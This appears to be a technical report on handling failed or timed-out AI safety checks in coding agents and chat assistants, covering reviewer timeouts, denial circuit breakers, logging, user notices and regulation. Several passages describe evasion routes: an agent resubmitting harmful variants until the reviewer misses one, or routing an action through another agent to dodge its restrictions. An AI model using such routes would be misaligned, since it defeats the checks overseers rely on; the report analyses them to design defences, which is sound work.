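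Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Accounts of what happens to the action after a timeout conflict, even on the same blog. In *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong*, Vaughan (2026) writes that timeouts and denials both go to the user, who can override them ("Guardian" is an earlier name for the reviewer). In *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*, Vaughan describes a timeout as a plain denial.

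The primary sources support the second account. Navigara's *Charley Cunningham* quotes an OpenAI developer's description of the code change, in which the reviewer "fail-closes on timeout, startup failure, malformed output, or any other review error". According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex returns the result to the agent, which may then ask the user. The snapshot is consistent with this, since four of the seven denials never reached a person. Codex therefore withholds the action when its reviewer fails, and doesn't automatically ask the user instead.

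Earlier versions of Codex also failed closed, but they reported failures misleadingly. Until April 2026, according to Vaughan, timeouts looked the same as denials in the interface, so people looked for mistakes in their policies when the problem was a slow network. If a review finished without returning an assessment, Codex denied the action and rated its risk "high". Codex was right to block the action, but the rating had no assessment behind it, and any count of high-risk actions would have included these failed reviews.

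### The limit on repeated denials

An agent that keeps submitting requests may eventually get a harmful action past the reviewer. Codex therefore has a circuit breaker that aborts the current turn (the agent's work on one user message) after three denials in a row, or after 10 in the last 50 reviews.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of harmful actions in a synthetic test of overeager agents. If an agent proposes variants of the same harmful action, and the reviewer catches each one independently with that probability, the chance that at least one gets through is about 26% in three attempts (1 − 0.903³) and about 64% in ten. The variants are unlikely to be independent, because a reviewer that recognises the first will usually recognise the second. The true chances are therefore probably lower, but they still rise with each attempt, so the number of attempts needs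 a limit.

The second limit is necessary because any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. An agent that mixes harmless requests with harmful ones might never reach three denials in a row, but it would still reach 10 in 50.

False alarms should rarely trip this breaker. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied about 1% of the actions it reviewed. If denials were independent, the chance of any given three consecutive reviews all being denials would be about one in a million. Three denials in a row are therefore good evidence that something is wrong with the agent's behaviour or that the policy doesn't suit the task.

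### Anthropic's Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode has similar limits but responds differently. According to Anthropic, after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it pauses and goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the next action. Anthropic's own test with paid testers suggests that the user may be a weaker reviewer than the classifier. But users may read these requests because they are rare, appearing only after several blocks.

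Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks covers the whole session, whereas Codex counts only the last 50 reviews of a turn. If Claude Code's classifier blocked 1% of the actions it reviewed, an agent that did nothing unusual would reach the limit after about 2,000 reviews. Someone who leaves an agent running for days could therefore return to a paused session, and the pause would be little evidence that the agent had misbehaved.

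Anthropic treats blocked actions differently from missing verdicts, and it distinguishes several kinds of missing verdict. The table shows the main cases for a session with a user present.

| What happened | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The classifier's model is unavailable | Doesn't approve the action, and names the cause if known, such as "overloaded" or "timed out" |
| The classifier's response is unreadable | Blocks the action, though a retry usually works |
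| Another safety check refuses the classifier's request | Denies the action and informs the agent that this is no judgement of it and that retrying won't help |
| The conversation is too long to check, and Claude Code can't shorten it | Asks the user |
| A server should have reviewed the action but gave no verdict | Denies the action, and ends the turn after ten such responses in a row |
| The classifier is unavailable to review a finished subagent's work | Delivers the subagent's report with a note to verify the work |

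A subagent is a helper that does part of a task for the main agent. The last row is the only one where unreviewed material goes through. This is more defensible than it looks, because the classifier has already had the chance to review the subagent's individual actions, and any action the main agent takes based on the report must still pass the usual checks. But the note relies on a model to read a warning and act on it.

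The agent can still take some safe actions while the classifier is unavailable. Reads, searches and edits inside the working directory skip the classifier, according to Anthropic's *Error reference* as of May 2026.

Claude Code also mixed up the two kinds of result before version 2.1.225. A refusal of the classifier's own request produced the same message as a genuine block and counted towards the limits of three and 20, so a technical fault could have looked like an agent repeatedly attempting dangerous actions. As far as the documents show, the two companies made the same correction independently, which suggests that the distinction matters in practice.

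Claude Code also, in a limited way, treats a review as evidence only for the exact command reviewed. Users can install hooks, short programs that run at set points and can change a command. If a hook changes a command after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the command because the review no longer covers what would run. The agent can then submit the new version for review.

The products differ most in unattended runs. If Claude Code has no way to ask a person, the run ends after ten responses without a verdict. Repeated blocks don't end it. The blocked actions don't run, but the agent keeps working and can keep trying alternatives. Codex's documented breaker counts only denials and stops the agent after repeated ones. An operator would do best with both limits, because repeated denials may mean that the agent is looking for a way around the check, while repeated missing verdicts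 mean that further attempts are pointless until somebody repairs the reviewer.

When rules differ between agents, one agent can also be used to get around another's restrictions. Vaughan gives the example of a team in which the developer agent may install a software package from the internet and the tester agent may not. He treats this as an inconvenience, because the work stalls when the tester's reviewer rejects the installation. But an agent that directs both could have the developer install the package instead, making the tester's restriction ineffective. To prevent this, requirements that apply to effects, as in ARGUS, would have to cover the whole team.

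### Approval requests and weaker settings

The evidence from both companies suggests that asking the user about every action, the obvious fallback when the reviewer is down, can do lasting damage.

Trębacz and colleagues describe three ways users respond when approval requests keep interrupting them. Some switch to Full Access, a mode in which the sandbox blocks nothing. Others write rules that are far too broad. A "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users let every command that begins with `python` run outside the sandbox, which removes most of its protection because a Python program can do almost anything. One configuration file allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its protections switched off. The rest of the users keep approving commands without fully understanding them.

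According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

Neither set of figures proves that the prompts caused these choices. Some users would have wanted fewer restrictions anyway, Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many users switched to Full Access, and both companies were introducing automatic review as the solution. The explanation is still plausible, and Anthropic reports that its customer Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

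In OpenAI's snapshot, three of 10,000 actions led to a question for the user while the reviewer was working. If Codex asked about every action the reviewer would have handled, an outage would raise that to 720 questions, 240 times as many. A user who switched to Full Access after the fiftieth question might never switch back, and would then be less protected long after the reviewer recovered. Codex can avoid most of the questions by withholding those actions while it continues to work inside the sandbox. The user can still approve an action that can't wait.

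The settings can also limit the damage from broad permissions that users granted earlier out of frustration. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to let any program run, such as one that allows every Python command, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox if their reviewer handles too many routine actions, for instance by allowing `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, rather than every command that starts with `python`.

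A few actions should always go to a person, and Claude Code has a suitable design for when the user may be away. When the agent tries to delete something like the user's home directory in a terminal session, auto mode asks the user and starts a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code denies the command and gives the agent instructions on what to do instead. After three unanswered questions, it stops asking and immediately denies further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message.

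## Outcomes that users and reviewers can read

A user who returns to find that Claude Code has denied a deletion needs to know whether a check flagged the command as dangerous or nobody answered the question in time. A chat user whose answer never appeared needs similar information. The pipeline can provide this only if it ends every request with a named *outcome* and stores that outcome explicitly, so that nobody has to infer it from error codes.

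The chat assistant has five outcomes:

| Outcome | Condition | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | Every required detector returned "safe" | The ordinary answer |
| Answered with reduced checks | A required verdict is missing, none is "unsafe", and the rule for that route allows a release | An answer with a notice |
| Sent to a person | A required verdict is missing, none is "unsafe", the rule calls for review, and the queue has room | A notice with a time limit |
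| Withheld | A required verdict is missing, none is "unsafe", and the pipeline can neither release the answer nor send it to a person | A fixed text or approved sources |
| Refused | A required detector returned "unsafe" | A refusal |

If one verdict is unsafe and another is missing, the outcome is still "refused". A flag from the backup detector leads to "withheld" instead. In the earlier example, only one in 144 of the backup's flags was correct, compared with about one in 12 of the main detector's, so calling these cases refusals would wrongly accuse many people. If a reviewer later releases an answer, the pipeline adds a second entry and keeps the first.

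An answer can be fully checked and still be incomplete. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes "partial" answers, which the chatbot gives when official guidance covers only some of a question. If such an answer passes every check, its outcome is still "answered".

Outcomes also need more values than detectors return. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, as of April 2026 the chatbot's check for jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into misbehaving) returned "pass" or "fail". Its check on answers returned "False" if the answer was fine, or "True" with the numbers of the rules it broke. Neither set of values includes one for a check that didn't finish. The surrounding code may well handle that case, but a developer who built the outcomes directly from these values couldn't record it.

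### "Could not check" and "judged unsafe"

Users should respond differently to a timeout than to a refusal. Sending the same question again five minutes after a timeout will probably work, but after a refusal it probably won't, and the user should reword the question or look elsewhere. A parent who gets a refusal during an outage may keep rewording a question that was fine, or conclude that the subject is forbidden.

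*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Airbnb's customer-support assistant, which handles millions of conversations a month. When the assistant can't proceed normally, it falls back to a cautious reply based on the information it already has, and it logs what triggered the fallback. It records infrastructure failures, such as timeouts and malformed tool results, separately from policy failures, such as a case in which no permitted action applies. Different teams fix the two kinds of failure, so an engineer needs to know which kind occurred to call the right one.

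Airbnb's "policy failures" aren't unsafe verdicts, so the chat assistant would need a label for those as well. Malomgré and Simoens separate unsafe actions from uncertain ones in their example policy. Their enforcement layer stops both, but automatically sends only the uncertain ones to the audit queue, so reviewers spend their time on cases the detector couldn't classify.

When a user appeals a refusal, a reviewer has to decide whether the detector was right. If the verdict is missing, the reviewer can simply run the check, since there is no finding to overturn. The distinction also affects penalties. Suppose the operator warns any account with three refusals in a day. If the pipeline recorded missing verdicts as refusals, a user who tried three times during the 21-minute outage would get a warning just for retrying.

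The wording of a log entry can obscure whether a check crashed or the answer failed it. Twilio's *99004* documents an error called "Guardrails response check failed". According to the description, the check ran and the answer failed it, but an engineer could easily read the name as meaning that the check had crashed. Twilio has since discontinued the product. WSO2's *Guardrail Error Response* is clearer. When a request or response violates a policy, the gateway returns HTTP status 446, which it uses for guardrail interventions, and names the guardrail, the direction (request or response) and the reason. An operator could use the same format with a different code for checks that return no verdict.

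### One complete record

Late one evening, a parent opens the chat assistant from the medicines page and asks whether a child can take two cold remedies together. The main model writes a draft, and then the output classifier times out. The pipeline records the four detectors like this:

| Detector | Version | Deadline | Status | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier | 4.2 | 0.2 seconds | Safe | 0.05 seconds |
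| Output classifier | 7.1 | 2.7 seconds | Missing: timed out | 3.1 seconds; the late verdict was "safe", and the pipeline didn't use it |
| Personal-data detector | 3.0 | 2.7 seconds | Safe | 0.04 seconds |
| Reviewing language model | 12, with policy text 31 | 12 seconds | Safe | 1.3 seconds |

Without the status column, a reviewer couldn't tell a timeout from a crash, or a detector that passed the draft from one that never ran on it. Some products mark only the turns in which a guardrail fired, as transcripts in PolyAI's customer-service platform can. An unmarked turn could then mean that the guardrail found nothing or that it didn't run, unless another log records the difference.

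The detector's version matters because the operator may change a threshold the next day. A reviewer who reran the check would then be using a different version, and might wrongly conclude that the original had made a mistake. In the design by Malomgré and Simoens, the safety component can return its version identifier with its score for this sort of reason.

Latency helps explain the timeout. A verdict that arrives 0.4 seconds late suggests the deadline is slightly too tight, while one that never arrives suggests an outage. Zhao and colleagues break down each turn's latency by stage. In their live test, guardrails and final formatting took a median of about 0.7 seconds, while planning and tool calls took about 2.8 seconds. An engineer who saw only the total might have started by speeding up the wrong stage.

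The rest of the record covers what the pipeline did with these results.

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer couldn't work out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and request number | 3 October, 21:14:06, request 48151 | Which outage or complaint this request belongs to |
| Route | Medicines, from the page where the chat opened | Why a stricter rule applied |
| Required detectors | All four | Whether an absent detector failed or was never needed |
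| Rule | Medicines, version 9: withhold if a required verdict is missing and no reviewer is free | Whether the software followed the operator's policy |
| Outcome and cause | Withheld; infrastructure failure | Which team should act |
| Fallback | Fixed text 3, from the app's own copy | Whether the phone numbers were up to date |
| Text shown | "We couldn't finish a safety check on this answer, so we haven't shown it. We haven't judged your question to be unsafe. You can try again in a few minutes, or call one of the numbers below." | What the user knew when deciding what to do next |
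| Content | A reference to the question and draft, stored separately | Whether the draft was harmful |
| Review state | Not sent to a person, because the queue was full; the user can ask for a review | Whether anyone still has to act |

The phone numbers below the text are for a pharmacist and a crisis line. The record stores the exact words as well as the text's number. If it stored only the number, and somebody edited text 3 in November without changing that number, the record would point to words that this parent never saw.

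If a reviewer takes the case, the review state should include what the reviewer had on screen, what they decided and when. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors aren't enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. Many serious failures come from the handover between them, for instance when nobody is sure who was supposed to check, and a log that ends with "sent to a person" would not show this.

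### The privacy cost of keeping the content

The question and the draft are the most useful parts of the record for an appeal, but leaking them would also do the most harm because they may contain a diagnosis, a child's name or an admission of a crime. If the chat assistant kept everything for 30 days, it would hold about 30 million exchanges. Keeping content only for the roughly 4,000 daily requests that lack a verdict would reduce that to about 120,000, plus any refusals that users could still appeal.

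DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from October 2025, states that the service stores questions, answers and the individual model responses for 12 months. Staff need permission to read them, and the administration system logs access. An earlier design record, Government Digital Service's *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024), gives two reasons for long-term storage: later analysis and having a log of the system's behaviour "in case of any liability issues". The team planned to export this data so that they could eventually delete it from the application's database.

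The service also tries to avoid storing personal data. It searches each question for common formats such as email addresses and card numbers, rejects the question if it finds one, and tells the user. Only questions that pass go into permanent storage. But this search misses some personal data, and the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions* warn users that the system will process any personal data that its filters don't remove.

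Liability is a decent reason to keep the record for a year, but a weaker one to keep every conversation that long. The chat assistant could delete the content after a month and keep the other fields. Storing only a reference to the content in the main record makes this easy, and lets engineers investigate timeouts without opening the conversation. If the personal-data detector failed, the operator should run it over the stored text once it recovers and mask whatever it finds. The account identifier should also be deleted early, because even without content, an entry showing that a particular account asked about medicines at 21:14 reveals something about the user.

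Keeping content for only a month also has a drawback for users. If a parent complains in December about an answer from October, nobody will be able to reread it.

### What to tell the user

If the service shows no message when a detector fails or is too slow, the user sees either a blank space or an unchecked answer that looks like a checked one. The blank space prevents harm from the unchecked answer, but the user may keep waiting or assume the app has crashed.

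A generic error is slightly better, because the user knows to stop waiting, but they still don't know whether to try again. It can also hide a deliberate refusal. In an FAQ about ServiceNow's workplace software, Snyder explains that when a guardrail blocks a summary for offensive content or a security problem, a support agent sees "There was an error summarizing your incident." The agent may reasonably report a bug, and an engineer may then spend an hour looking for it.

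A plain statement that a check didn't finish avoids both problems, and it doesn't need much detail. *Output guardrails* reports that the GOV.UK Chat team considered naming the guardrail that an answer had failed, but chose a single general message under pressure to meet the pilot date. It adds that the wording hadn't received the same design work as the rest of the service. For a missing verdict, a general message is probably right anyway. "The output classifier timed out" means nothing to a parent with a sick child, who mainly needs to know whether to retry, reword the question or call someone. If the input is too long, though, the notice has to mention the length, because retrying will never work.

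An answer with reduced checks needs a notice separate from the usual disclaimer. According to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), users expected accuracy warnings and appreciated features for checking answers at the source. But users can't tell from a warning that appears on every answer whether the detectors ran.

People learn to ignore notices that appear too often. If 0.4% of requests lack a verdict, someone who asks one question a day will see the notice about once every eight months, which seems rare enough that they will still read it.

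### Do plain notices help attackers?

Like Fable 5's visible safeguards, plain notices can help attackers probe the system. Someone who pastes in a strange mixture of alphabets and reads "we couldn't finish a safety check" can refine the input until it breaks the detector every time. This is a realistic concern, since GOV.UK Chat received 508 jailbreak attempts during two pilots.

If the route fails closed, the attacker gains little, because breaking the detector only gets them a fixed text. They could probably guess that the detector timed out anyway, since a response that always arrives just after 2.7 seconds looks like a timeout. A generic error would mainly confuse honest users, who don't run experiments to find out what went wrong.

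Telling users about a missing check is riskier when the route fails open, because an attacker who reads "this answer had fewer checks than usual" learns that now is a good time to ask. Hiding the notice wouldn't fix this, because an attacker can also see that requests which used to fail now succeed. The operator has to limit what the model can discuss on that route and how often one account can trigger a missing verdict. A route probably shouldn't fail open if the operator wouldn't be comfortable with attackers knowing that it does.

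An operator can also state the outcome clearly while keeping the mechanism private. Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the team published the program's logic but withheld the prompts, because jailbreak testing had shown that access to them would give an attacker "a significant advantage". A notice can likewise leave out the detector's name, its score and the words that triggered it.

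### Verdict coverage

The operator can now count things. *Verdict coverage* is the share of released answers for which every required detector gave a verdict:

coverage = released answers with every required verdict / all released answers

Operators should calculate coverage separately for each route and each detector, because a high average can hide a serious gap. Suppose the chat assistant releases 980,000 answers in a day, and 1,960 of them lack at least one required verdict. Overall coverage is 99.8%. If all 1,960 came from a new voice mode that gives 2,000 answers a day, coverage there is 2%, probably because nobody connected one of the detectors.

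Coverage also has some blind spots:

- A service that withheld everything with a missing verdict would have perfect coverage, even on a day when it turned away half its users. The operator has to look at the number of withheld answers too.
- A detector that gives every text the same score still counts as having returned a verdict. Test texts with known verdicts can expose it.
- An answer that bypasses the pipeline leaves no record, so it is missing from both halves of the fraction. Comparing the log with the model supplier's bill can reveal this. If the bill shows 1,000,000 calls and the pipeline recorded 985,000, somebody needs to find the other 15,000.

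Airbnb's results show why the first of these matters. Zhao and colleagues report that the share of replies with invented actions, such as a refund option that doesn't exist, fell from 2.14% to zero. They call this the delivered rate because the software blocks any action that isn't on the approved list and logs the blocked attempts separately. An operator who saw only the delivered rate wouldn't notice if the model started inventing ten times as many actions.

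### Deliberate failure tests

When coverage is high, the failure-handling code rarely runs, so the operator has to break a detector on purpose to learn whether that code works.

Before a release, the operator can make each detector fail in five ways: crash, time out, return unreadable text, skip an input and give a constant score. With four detectors and four routes, that makes 80 tests, which can be automated. Each test should check the outcome, the record and the words on the screen, and that the service returns to normal when the detector does. A test that looks only for a blocked answer would pass even if the block was logged as a refusal. The operator should also make all four detectors fail at once, since they may share a supplier.

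Some faults appear only in production, where the access keys, time limits and traffic are real. The safest first test uses made-up requests from test accounts. The operator could then disable the output classifier for 1% of general questions for ten minutes. If all the assistant's traffic were general questions, about 69 people would get either an answer checked by the backup or a fixed text. This would make the service worse for them, but the harm would be small compared with first discovering the fault when it affects 14,600 people. The test should exclude questions about medicines, and an engineer should be ready to stop it.

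Tests can miss an intermittent fault. If *n* independent tests produce no leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean tests, leaks could still occur in about 1% of failures. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests.

### Later scanning and alerts

When a detector recovers, the operator can run it over the answers that went out without it. It would flag about 11 of the 1,960 answers in the coverage example, assuming the main detector's error rates and the share of harmful drafts from the earlier outage example. One of the 11 is likely to be harmful, and a reviewer could read them all in 15 minutes. The operator can then contact any user who received a harmful answer and left contact details, and check whether the route should have been open during the outage.

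The Government Digital Service also describes automated monitoring that checks GOV.UK Chat's answers after the fact and flags possible safety and quality problems for human review. Its *govuk-chat-monitoring* lists a separate private codebase for finding "unintended responses". Keeping this code outside the main application is sensible because a fault in the application is then less likely to disable the monitoring too.

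If 4,000 verdicts go missing each day, nobody will read an alert for each one. As of October 2024, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Alerts* listed eight alerts. Only one, for a high rate of server errors, paged the staff on duty. The other seven went to a chat channel. Two of these went off when the service had used more than 80% of its allowance with its model supplier, so engineers could act before requests started to fail.

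GOV.UK Chat's paging alert ignored HTTP status 503, because the service used that code when staff had switched it off on purpose. That was reasonable there, but the same rule could hide failures elsewhere. MuleSoft's software returns a 503 when a safety check times out, so an operator using it with that alert rule could withhold every answer for hours without anyone being paged. Giving each outcome its own name avoids confusing a deliberate shutdown with a safety check that timed out.

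The chat assistant normally has about three missing verdicts a minute. It could page an engineer when the count reaches 35 a minute, or about 5% of traffic. If one detector failed completely, the count would pass that level within seconds of the first missed deadline. A detector that lost 1% of its verdicts would add only seven a minute, too few to trigger a page. A daily report would catch this smaller failure, because the missing verdicts would total 10,000 a day, ten times the usual number for one detector.

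### What official texts require

The European Union's AI Act sets record-keeping requirements for "high-risk" systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Articles 14 and 15, on human oversight and robustness, follow the same timetable. A general chat assistant is probably not high-risk, so its operator might use these articles only as a guide.

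Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on the market and follow its operation (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). A missing verdict seems relevant to all three. But Article 12 lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It doesn't mention detector status, versions or outcomes for other systems, so an operator could log every crash as a refusal and argue that it had recorded the event.

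Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use, which includes being able to notice malfunctions, override the output and stop the system safely. The article doesn't prescribe any wording, but such oversight is hard if the screen shows "error" for both a broken detector and a dangerous request.

The European Commission's *Article 15* comes closest to addressing failed checks. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and suggests redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The word "may" leaves the choice to the provider. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, which reproduces part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation". This is the usual engineering meaning of "fail-safe", and the opposite of "Fail-Safe Mode" in OpenAI's Guardrails library.

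Regulators' advice could be more specific. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes an item on whether the provider has completed and recorded tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions". A report on the 80 failure tests would be good evidence for that item.

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to show that a system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge, and to track response times for failures.

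Neither the Act nor the framework sets a deadline for a detector or a minimum verdict coverage, says whether a given kind of request should fail open or closed, or requires a notice when a safety check fails to finish. Leaving these open is reasonable, because a four-second limit that suits a chat assistant would be far too long for a braking system. An operator therefore has to choose its own numbers and write them down, with reasons, before an auditor or an injured user asks for them.
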